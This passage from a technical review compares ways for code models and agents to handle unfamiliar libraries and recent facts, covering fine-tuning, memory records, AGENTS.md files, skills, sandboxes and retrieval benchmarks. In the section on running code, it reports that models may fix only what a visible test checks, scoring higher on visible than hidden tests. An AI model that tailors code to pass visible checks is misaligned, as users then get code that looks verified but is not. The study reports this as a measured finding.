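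| ndonnx, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.4% | 28.4% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 45.4% | 56.4% |
| ndonnx, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 15.7% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 22.8% | 36.8% |
| numba-cuda, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10.6% | 8.1% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 19.3% | 28.7% |
| numba-cuda, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.0% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 35.6% | 33.4% | 38.2% |
| numba-cuda, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 6.8% | 13.1% | 23.6% | 25.1% | 27.8% |

With one attempt allowed, models trained with PriCoder scored 13.5 to 27.8 points higher than the untrained models. The paper gives a range of 13.5 to 31.7 because it also includes scores that allow three or five attempts. In five of the six comparisons, the trained model did better with no documentation than the untrained model did with exactly the right specifications. The trained model with those specifications did best in all six.

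Adding a real search usually made the trained models worse. The search found only 23% of the required functions for ndonnx and 4% for numba-cuda, so most of the retrieved text was irrelevant. The models had also trained without any documentation in their prompts, so they may not have learned to use it.

PriCoder teaches a model to use the particular library it is trained on. After training on numba-cuda tasks, Qwen scored 23.6% on ndonnx, almost the same as with no training. Fine-tuning Qwen on numba-cuda's source code lowered its score on that library from 16.0% to 2.4%, so learning how a function works internally evidently doesn't teach a model how to call it.

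General programming ability mostly fell by less than 3 points on one standard test, though in one case it fell by 6. Adding library pages to every prompt did far more damage. With numba-cuda pages, Qwen's score on ordinary Python problems fell from 85.4% to 59.0%, and Llama tried to use a GPU to check whether a dictionary's keys were lower case. A search system that can choose to retrieve nothing would avoid most of this damage.

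Preparing a model for ndonnx took 16 to 28 hours on a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips, or 125 to 219 chip-hours. Writing and filtering the training tasks took nearly all of that time, and the fine-tuning took about 40 minutes. A smaller training set is a reasonable compromise, because DeepSeek-Coder achieved more than half as much gain with 1,000 tasks as with 20,000, measured with five attempts per task. Training data written by one model also works for others, so a company could reuse the data when it changes models.

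### Keeping notes instead of retraining

MemCoder, a system by Li and colleagues, keeps records of earlier attempts instead of changing the model's weights. For each function, it stores the latest working code and a note on past mistakes. It stores similar records for pairs of functions that pass data to each other, and for whole tasks. When a request arrives, it adds the relevant records to the retrieved documentation. It then runs the model's code and updates the records. If the code fails, a language model decides which function or combination was at fault and rewrites its note.

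The system picks past tasks by their similarity to the request, multiplied by

(passes + 1) / (passes + failures + 2)

A new record starts with a factor of 0.5. The factor rises to 0.9 after eight successes and no failures, and falls to 0.2 after three failures and no successes, so unhelpful records gradually drop out of use.

One note told the model to convert raw data with `ndonnx.asarray` before comparing arrays, the same step DeepSeek-Coder had missed before `ndonnx.multiply`. The step was implicit in the documentation, but a direct instruction worked better.

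Across five models, two libraries and three search methods, the records raised the pass rate by an average of 18.4 points. With one search method, Qwen3-32B improved from 32.5% to 62.7% on ndonnx, compared with 51.5% when it had perfect documentation but no records.

The feedback, however, came from the benchmark's own tests. A programmer would need a good test for every task to get the same benefit, because without one the system would detect little except crashes. The tasks may also resemble each other more than everyday requests do. Llama 3.1 8B reached 46.0% on numba-cuda with all the records, but only 15.9% without the records from earlier tasks. When Li and colleagues checked 150 of the system's decisions and notes by hand, about a fifth were wrong.

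In a test with GLM-4-Plus, a large model from China's Zhipu, the records added about 4.1 million tokens over the 356 tasks and cost only about $2.84 in total.

### Skills in the weights, details in the prompt

*NovelAPIBench* concludes that training should teach models how to use documentation, while retrieval should supply details that change, such as signatures. The argument for this split depends largely on what happens when a library releases a new version.

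| Method | Preparation | What to redo when the library changes |
|---|---|---|
| SFT or RAFT on other functions | 1,502 tasks with solutions, one training run | Update the documentation |
| ReCode | About 2,000 examples that experts have checked, 5,000 training steps | Add the new release note to the prompt |
| PriCoder | Up to 20,000 synthetic tasks, 125 to 219 chip-hours | Replace tasks that use the old functions and train again |
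| MemCoder | None, but every task needs a test | Remove outdated records, or wait until they cause failures |

Neither paper tested a second release, so the entries for PriCoder and MemCoder are inferences from how the methods work. Both methods could make it harder to move to a new version of a library. A model trained with PriCoder would remember the old version, which could conflict with the new documentation. MemCoder would keep recommending an old call as long as it still passed its tests, as a call using seaborn's `bw` might.

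For a library that changes often, the evidence supports dividing the work as *NovelAPIBench* suggests. ReCode supports this too, because its models followed invented updates that were not in their training examples. But PriCoder shows that a model can store the details in its weights with enough practice. Its ndonnx training set had over 100 tasks for each of the library's 179 functions, compared with two per function in the *NovelAPIBench* experiment. For a stable private library that many programmers use daily, a day of training could be worth it, ideally with good documentation in the prompt.

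The fine-tuned models all have at most 14 billion weights, and larger models may already have much of the skill that fine-tuning adds. On the 1,476 tasks that three sizes of Qwen had in common, the 14-billion-weight model without fine-tuning scored 85.0% with full documentation and the 7-billion-weight one scored 71.6%. That 13-point gain is about the same as RAFT's. Larger models also write a home-made version less often, with the rate falling from 7.2% of tasks for the smallest model to 1.0% for the largest, which has 32 billion weights. In the *ReCode* test, the 32-billion-weight Qwen without fine-tuning came within 3 points of the best fine-tuned small model.

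Stronger models are difficult to test on these libraries because the libraries may no longer be unfamiliar to them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists what appears to be a training cutoff of April 30, 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By then, both libraries had been public for almost two years. Li and colleagues give the same reason for not using the latest models.

Stronger models still sometimes overlook information in their prompts. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) tested whether models could work out what hidden functions do by trying inputs, which is a different task from reading documentation. Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, saw one function return false for "ABC" but still concluded that it returns true for any text with a capital letter. Invented facts played almost no part (0.7%) in the failures of the three strongest models.

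*To See is Not to Master* points out that private libraries often contain confidential code, which a company may not want to send to an outside provider. A company that has to run its own model is more likely to use a small one, like those in these experiments, and has the most to gain from training it.

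## Do coding agents look things up when they need to?

In most retrieval experiments, every prompt automatically includes documentation. A coding agent usually decides whether to look something up, so it can also fail by never looking. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used its web-search tool in the test by Cipollone and colleagues. Later tests show that agents skip documentation less often when their instructions tell them to read it, but how much this helps depends heavily on who ran the test and what the tasks required.

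### How an agent gets documentation

A model can only write text. To work as an agent it needs a harness, a program that carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results and decides what goes into the prompt. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode are all harnesses. In 2026 they offer four main routes to documentation:

- Web search: the model writes a query, and the harness returns pages from the open web.
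- A documentation server: the model sends a request to a program that holds current documentation, usually through the Model Context Protocol.
- A skill: a folder with a file of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference pages. The model opens it on demand.
- A project file: a text file in the project's main folder, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness puts into the prompt at the start of every session.

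Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, describe how skills work. When a session starts, the harness puts only the name and short description of each installed skill into the prompt. It loads the rest of a skill only if the model judges from these that the skill applies. This keeps the prompt short, so a programmer can install dozens of skills. A project file needs no such judgement, but it takes up space in every session, so a whole manual rarely fits.

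### Deciding from a name and a description

A skill can help only if the model opens it. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a job needs four skills and an agent opens each with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, it opens all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). They also cite work in which 26.4% of skills sampled from public GitHub repositories had no description that a model could use to choose them. They plan 20,400 trials, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four harnesses, to find out what makes agents open the right skill.

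Even with better descriptions, the main difficulty is that the model uses the same weights to write a call and to decide whether it needs help with that call. A model that has memorised seaborn's `bw` argument has no reason to open a page about violin plots.

Records of real work suggest that agents seldom read API documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analysed 557 sessions that developers had shared. Agents read, searched or edited documentation files 3,033 times, but only 40 of those cases (1.3%) involved an API reference. Most involved project files and notes that agents had written for themselves. Agents next read code after 31% of 2,034 failed tests, builds or commands, tried the same thing again after 20%, and read documentation after 5.4%.

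These shares are probably too low, because Gao and Chen could see only files inside the project. They missed web pages, explanations inside the source code, and project files that the harness loaded automatically. Many of the failures probably had nothing to do with a library. But the pattern is still a bad sign for any system that relies on errors to prompt an agent to read the documentation.

### Vercel's test of Next.js 16

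Vercel makes Next.js, a framework for building websites in JavaScript. Version 16 added features that were missing from the models' training data, such as `'use cache'`, which marks code whose result Next.js should store and reuse. In January 2026 Vercel tested whether agents could use these features and reported the results in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. The agents worked under four conditions: no documentation, a skill containing the documentation, the same skill plus an instruction to use it, and an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md.

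| Condition | Builds | Passes code checker | Passes tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The skill alone made no difference, and in 56% of cases the agent never opened it. With the instruction, agents opened it more than 95% of the time.

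The order of steps in the instruction also mattered. When Vercel told agents that they must use the skill, they read the documentation first and overlooked things in the project. In one `'use cache'` task, they wrote the page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's settings file. Agents told to explore the project first and then open the skill got both right.

The index was only 8 kilobytes long. It listed the documentation files, which were in a project folder, but not their contents, and included an instruction to prefer "retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning". Vercel's explanation, that the index won because it left the agent no decision to make, is only partly right, since the agent still had to open the files. But the agent no longer had to work out that relevant documentation existed, and the instruction discouraged it from relying on its memory. The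 test cannot show which helped more.

All of these results rest on very few tasks, probably 19, since every percentage in the table matches a whole number of tasks out of 19. Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because the test score fell from 63% to 58%, but that is a difference of one task. The index beat the instructed skill by four tasks. If the two were equally good and differed on only four tasks, all four would favour the same one about one time in eight.

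The second row is also slightly odd. If opening the skill in 95% of cases added 26 points, opening it in 44% of cases should have added about 12, or two tasks, but it added none. Agents may have opened the skill mainly for tasks they could already solve, or the result may be luck.

Vercel has since built the idea into Next.js. From version 16.2, released in March 2026, the Next.js (2026) package contains its own documentation, and new projects start with an AGENTS.md that tells agents to read it. Since version 16.3, according to the Next.js guide for coding agents, the development server also adds this instruction to existing projects when it detects an agent. Upgrading replaces the documentation along with the code, so an agent that reads it gets the pages for the installed release. The guide now recommends skills only for jobs with several steps, such as moving a site to a new feature.

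### Results for the models of autumn 2026

The Next.js project reruns its tests as new models appear. In early November 2026, the results covered 16 current models, and the percentages were consistent with a set of 28 tasks. Five models (GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon) solved every task without the AGENTS.md file. The table shows the other eleven.

| Model | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md | Extra tasks solved, out of 28 |
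|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 100% | 2 |
| Pixel Canary | 93% | 100% | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 86% | 100% | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% | 96% | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 82% | 100% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 100% | 5 |
| Cursor Composer 2.5 | 82% | 96% | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 82% | 93% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 75% | 93% | 5 |

The best models no longer need the file for these tasks. Their training data may now include Next.js 16, or they may find the documentation inside the package without being told to. The results don't show which explanation is right, and only the second ability would help with a library released last week.

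Older models gained more. Claude Sonnet 4.6, last tested in April, went from 43% to 75%. Both figures are probably too low, because Next.js counts a task that a model never attempted as a failure. Eight of the older models score exactly 75% with the file, which would make sense if seven of the 28 tasks are new and these models solved the other 21. On those 21 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 would have risen from 57% to 100%.

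The scoring is generous because a task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts would pass 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% of the time. The second column may also be unable to show a decline, because Next.js describes it as the additional tasks solved with documentation. None of the 38 models on the page does worse with the file, but this scoring might hide tasks that the file made harder.

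Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, for a different web framework, show how much repeated attempts can matter. In early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97% of the Nuxt tasks with repeated attempts but only 84% on the first try. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 100% and 97%. Nuxt does not publish a comparison of results with and without documentation.

### Tests by Google and Upstash

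Google has a similar problem with its own models. Programs reach the Gemini models through a software development kit (SDK), a library for that one service. Google has replaced its SDKs, but models still tend to write code for the old ones. For *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) of Google wrote a skill that describes the current SDKs and links to the documentation, and tested it on 117 requests for code.

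With Google's Gemini API Agent Skill, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 28.2% (33 requests) to 96.6% (113 requests), according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both started from 6.8% and also did very well with the skill. The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less, which Google attributes to weaker reasoning.

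This looks like the opposite of Vercel's result, but the tests differ in important ways. Schmid and McDonald counted an answer as a failure if it used an old SDK, a standard much easier to meet than producing working code. Every request concerned the Gemini API, so the skill was always relevant. They also gave the model the standard instructions of Google's harness and two tools, one for opening skills and one for downloading pages. Vercel's agents had a whole project to explore and more chances to leave the skill unused.

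Schmid and McDonald also warn that users have to update skills by hand. An old skill could therefore remain on a programmer's computer and recommend an SDK that Google has since replaced. It would do the same harm as a page from the wrong release, and it would also have the authority of an official instruction.

Google later tested the skill together with a documentation server in *Improve coding agents' performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills*. The combination scored 96.3%, no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro with the skill alone. Google also reports 63% fewer tokens per correct answer than without either tool. Most of that saving probably comes from getting more answers right. If the starting score was 28.2%, as it was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the higher pass rate alone would have cut the tokens per correct answer by 71%, so each request would have used about a quarter more tokens than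 without the tools.

Upstash sells Context7, a documentation server that covers many libraries. In its *Context7 vs Static LLM Knowledge*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 50 questions about libraries that had changed since its training or that it knew poorly. With Context7, the share of answers with code that failed to run fell from 26% to 2%, and outdated calls and patterns fell from 72 to 8. Upstash told the model to use the server, so the test measures how much the documentation helps, not whether the model would choose to look it up. In one case the model acknowledged that the server had returned the right method but still wrote the old one.

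Vercel, Google and Upstash each tested their own product, and chose tasks that models were likely to get wrong without it. Upstash acknowledges that its test covers the area where models are weakest. These tests are useful to people working with the same new features, but they overstate the benefit for ordinary work.

### What independent tests found

Researchers without a product to sell have mostly found smaller effects. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich and LogicStar.ai gave four agents real programming tasks with and without project files. They took 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file and 300 from an established benchmark, and ran tests to judge the results.

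The developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Model-written files lowered it by 0.5 to 2 points, also within the range of chance, and raised costs by 20% or more. The agents followed the files. They used a tool called `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost but seldom changed the outcome.

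Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared keeping a project file in the prompt with giving the agent a set of pages to open on demand. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3% of its runs with no project file, 55.6% with the file in the prompt and 55.6% with the pages. Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%, respectively. The study used at most 17 tasks, so it could have missed a real effect. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

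Khatri explains that in the failures that came closest to passing, the agents had usually made a mistake in design or logic that no fact in the file would have prevented. One agent was supposed to make a program renew its login before it expired, but made it retry after a failure instead. Vercel's tasks, by contrast, required features that the models had never seen.

The files also differed. The ones tested by Gloaguen and colleagues and by Khatri mostly describe a project's layout and habits, much of which an agent can learn by reading the code, while the Next.js file directs the agent to facts about a library. Gloaguen and colleagues' and Khatri's results therefore give good reason to doubt that long project descriptions help, but little evidence about whether an index of unfamiliar documentation does.

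Skills have done better in independent tests, at least when people choose them for the agent. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, using skills that people had picked for each task. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was smaller on the 16 software tasks, from 37.6% to 49.2%. Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills prescribed a heavy procedure where a simpler one would have worked.

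They also found that failing to open the skill was usually not the main problem, unlike in Vercel's test. This is probably because each task came with a few relevant skills rather than a large collection to search. SkillBuffBench will measure the difference by comparing hand-picked skills with an installed library, but its results were not yet out in November 2026. In the *SkillsBench* tests, compact skills added 19 points and comprehensive ones added less than one.

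In *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), the developers of Ruby on Rails, a long-established web framework, benchmarked eight models on 21 tasks that each had a ready-made solution in Rails. The models used that solution in only 8% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, and otherwise usually wrote their own. The tests checked what the code did, so home-made versions still passed 87% of the time, compared with 92% for runs that used the Rails function.

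When Kryukov and Petrov gave one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, the Rails guides and API documentation, it used the built-in functions more often, but its pass rate barely changed. Raising its reasoning effort from medium to high lifted the score from 73% to about 86%. Rails is old and well documented, so the models probably knew enough about it to solve the tasks without its best functions. In a benchmark that required a particular function, such as *NovelAPIBench*, the same documentation would have looked far more valuable.

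### Running the code

An agent can also discover its mistakes by running its code. Misra and colleagues tested agents on *GitChameleon 2.0*, their benchmark of problems tied to particular library versions. The agents could search the web in one of three ways, and some could also run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Model | Search method | No tools | Search only | Search and sandbox |
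|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DuckDuckGo | not reported | 41.7% | 55.3% |
| | Perplexity | not reported | 44.1% | 51.4% |
| | Gemini with web search | not reported | 40.0% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | DuckDuckGo | 45.1% | 46.0% | 49.8% |
| | Perplexity | 45.1% | 46.5% | 44.4% |
| | Gemini with web search | 45.1% | 44.1% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | DuckDuckGo | 49.1% | 23.9% | 33.2% |
| | Perplexity | 49.1% | 33.5% | 41.5% |
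| | Gemini with web search | 49.1% | 25.4% | 50.0% |

Web search alone barely helped Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-4o did much worse as an agent with search than when it answered directly. GPT-4o called the expected functions about as often in both cases, so the process of searching and writing an answer as an agent probably hurt it more than the search results did. The sandbox raised eight of the nine scores, and the average gain across all nine was 9 points. These models are from 2024, and newer ones use tools much better.

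Seeing a test result helps a model even more than having a sandbox. Misra and colleagues report that showing a model the result of one short visible test adds roughly 10 to 20 points, but the gains in their table range from 11 to 34 points on the hidden tests, with a median of 18. GPT-4.1-nano, which had been the weakest of the OpenAI models, gained the most, rising from 33.8% to 67.7%.

The repairs rarely came from finding the intended function. The share of answers that called every function in the reference solution changed by 1 or 2 points for most models, and by no more than 6 for any. The models mostly got a different solution to work or fixed how they used the function they already had.

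Running code helps models most with mistakes that stop the program. When a call uses a parameter that no longer exists, Python's error message includes the parameter and the line, so the model can correct the call without documentation. After the models saw the test result, syntax errors and undefined names fell by about 77% and missing attributes by 66%. Assertion errors, which occur when the code runs but fails a test, fell by only 50%.

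Even that figure depends on having a test. Without one, wrong results and outdated calls that still work produce no error. A model may also fix only what the visible test checks. GPT-4.1's pass rate rose by 28 points on the visible tests but by only 15 on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew for every model in the comparison.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

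An older idea is to let a program decide when to search, based on what the model has just written. Jain and colleagues proposed a version of this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024). In their basic method, documentation augmented generation (DAG), the model guesses the API call. The system searches the documentation with that guess, adds the pages it finds to the prompt and asks the model again.

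Irrelevant pages can make a right answer wrong, so the selective version, DAG++, searches only if the function the model guessed is missing from an index of known functions or the model gave its guess a low probability.

The index check catches invented functions but misses real ones used wrongly. Among the PyTorch answers that Cipollone and colleagues classified, it would have flagged just over 40% of the wrong answers from each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, because they used names that did not exist in the version in use. Most of the other wrong answers named a real function that did something else.

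The probability check fails where documentation matters most. As an invented example, suppose a model solves 70% of tasks with documentation, whatever the function, and the system searches whenever the model's confidence is below 70%. For a function that has not changed, the model might be 95% confident and right 95% of the time, so skipping the search is correct. For one that changed after training, it might still be 95% confident but right only 10% of the time, so skipping the search lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points. Such overconfidence is plausible because the training data contains years of code that uses the old call and no evidence of the change.

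Neither check would catch seaborn's `bw`, since `violinplot` is in the index and the model's confidence in the parameter is high. An instruction to read the relevant page before writing any code, like the one in the Next.js project file, does not depend on the model's confidence. It adds a step to every task, including those the model could have solved from memory.

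## Do the gains and failures look the same for facts outside software?

Models also have to choose between memory and search when answering questions about the world, and researchers studied that choice before most of the work on libraries. Rare and recent facts cause much the same problems as rare and recent functions. The differences mostly appear after the search, when the model has to choose which page to rely on and how to use it.

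### The early findings

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy depends on how often a fact appears in its training text. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted a training document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

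Questions about rare facts might be harder, so the researchers ran two checks. People given the background text did best on questions about the rarest facts. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell significantly if many documents had originally supported the answer. Frequency in the training text therefore causes at least part of the effect.

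The open GPT-Neo models did better at every level of rarity when given three Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 had found. They improved most on the rarest questions, where their memory was weakest.

Retrieval can also do harm, as *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) found with PopQA, a test of 14,000 questions about subjects such as people, places and films. PopQA measures how well known each subject is by its Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly from memory, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-known subjects. Adding one retrieved paragraph corrected its answer on 17% of the questions and spoiled a correct answer on 10%, a net gain of 7 points. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the corrected cases but only 14% of the spoiled ones. For famous subjects, memory alone matched or beat retrieval.

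Mallen and colleagues therefore searched only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold. Their best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. The same rule would work badly for software, because popularity does not indicate whether a library has changed since training.

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, directly tested how language models handle facts that change. They used 500 of the 600 questions in their benchmark, FreshQA, which fall into four equal groups: questions whose answers almost never change, questions whose answers change over several years, questions whose answers change within about a year, and questions that assume something false. GPT-4 answered each question without search results and then with ten dated Google results, ordered from oldest to newest. Any false or outdated statement counted as a failure,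 even if the main answer was right.

| Kind of question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results |
|---|---|---|
| Answer almost never changes | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Changes over several years | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Changes within about a year | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| Assumes something false | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All | 28.6% | 75.6% |

The strict marking inflates the gain on old facts. On valid questions about events before 2022, search results added 30.5 points under strict marking but only 9.9 when just the main answer had to be right. The overall score rose from 61.4% with one search result to 77.6% with fifteen.

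### Events after the cutoff

FreshQA has become easier to answer from memory, because its questions stay the same and many of the answers change slowly. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 74.3% of FreshQA questions without internet access, about as many as GPT-4 had answered with search three years earlier. On the fast-changing questions, it answered only 46.8% correctly.

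They built a replacement from recent news. GPT-5.1 wrote questions that require reading several articles about the same event, and a person checked 200 questions about events in November and December 2025. The models could make up to five searches and open up to five pages per question.

| Model | No search | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | 74.5 |
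| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% | 34.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% | 17.0 |

Models score above zero without search partly because they can guess well. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several guessed the CIA because of its history of covert operations abroad.

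Some of the remaining failures had little to do with understanding the news. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, wrote its search or page requests in the wrong format on 44% of the questions. Accuracy also depended heavily on the search system. GPT-5.2 reached 90% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40% with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues could not control how many searches these services made, however.

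Questions whose answers might change later were excluded, so the models had no outdated answers memorised, much as a model has no outdated knowledge of a library released last week.

### Facts that keep changing

When a fact changes repeatedly, old and new answers stay online together. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about such facts in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, drawing the questions from FreshQA and two harder collections. Search raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.6% to 70.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%. Google's open Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, barely improved, from 15.3% to 17.4%.

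GPT-5.4 improved only with good search. It scored 36.1% with results from DuckDuckGo and 41.0% with results from the search service Tavily, both below its score from memory. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored only 16.7% from memory and improved with every search tool. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) also found that built-in search gave the highest accuracy for all five models it tested on 500 FreshQA questions.

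To find out why answers failed, Hu and colleagues checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then reran each model with only the right pages and, if it passed, with the other pages as well. Of the GPT-5.4 failures they analysed, 88.9% involved a mistake in using the evidence and 27.8% a mistake in finding it, with some involving both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%.

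These percentages come from few cases. Together with the reported significance tests, they are consistent with 18 model failures among 43 answers marked wrong for GPT-5.4, and 26 among 51 for Gemini. The other 25 for each model were probably marked wrong because of a faulty reference answer or a marking error. Of the faulty reference answers, 76% had once been correct but were out of date.

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues kept the right pages fixed in the prompt and varied the extra pages, but not their approximate number or length.

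| Pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right pages | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With false pages too, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| With false pages too, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages did fairly little damage, because choosing the newest page usually gives the right answer. Pages that answer a slightly different question are harder to reject. One might give a figure for the United States when the question is about the whole world, and it may well be newer than the right page. The Polars page for `ends_with` misled a model in a similar way.

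The models relied heavily on labels such as dates and web domains. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web domains of correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6 points. Asking a model to judge each page before answering raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when the prompt included false pages with visible addresses, but it did not help when the extra pages were outdated rather than false.

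### Rare and specialist facts

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about a quintillion weights to match a strong retrieval system on rare facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that this was too pessimistic about what models can store. It analysed 4 million answers from 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but often failed to recall them, especially when the fact was rare or the question reversed the usual direction. Letting the models reason first recovered many of the missing answers. A search may therefore help a strong model recall something it has already encoded. This can't happen with a private library, because it wasn't in the model's training data.

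*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested models on clinical questions that standard guidelines do not cover. General and medical models both struggled without retrieval. Retrieval improved the results, but most search methods ranked the right document first less than half the time. Deep research systems, which search in many steps and write long reports, did much worse than ordinary retrieval. Some answers also addressed the right question at the wrong level of detail.

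The typical gain in medicine is modest. *RAG-X* (2026) cites pooled analyses in which retrieval multiplied the odds of good performance by 1.35. If "good performance" means a correct answer, a model that is right 60% of the time would be right about 67% of the time with retrieval.

Search can also be less reliable for rare subjects, including some where retrieval is most needed. *With Argus Eyes* cites work reporting that embedding search does far worse than BM25 on simple questions about named people and things, and that it generalises mainly to names common in its training data.

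### Training on new facts

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, used 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023 to compare retrieval with further training. They trained three small models on the relevant Wikipedia text, either unchanged or with ten paraphrases of each passage.

| Model | No help | Retrieval | Trained on the text | Trained with paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
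|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval won easily, and training made the models slightly worse at using retrieved passages. The test favoured retrieval somewhat, because GPT-4 had written the questions from the same passages that the search covered. Training succeeded in PriCoder, which used practice tasks, whereas Ovadia and colleagues used plain text. Practice in using a fact probably teaches more than text that states it.

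New facts can also damage old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Once it had learned them, its accuracy on the test questions dropped, roughly in line with this equation:

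accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Suppose half of the set is unknown. The equation predicts 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42 = 40.1% when the model has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned everything.

The damage was worst when the training data contained only facts the model did not know. The model scored 37.5% if training stopped at the best point, but 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Between those points, its accuracy on facts it had always answered correctly before training fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, but the model then learns few of the new facts.

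Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer small models, which lost about 15 points on facts they had known. Penalising each model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself cut the loss to about 2 points, and the models still learned nearly all the new facts.

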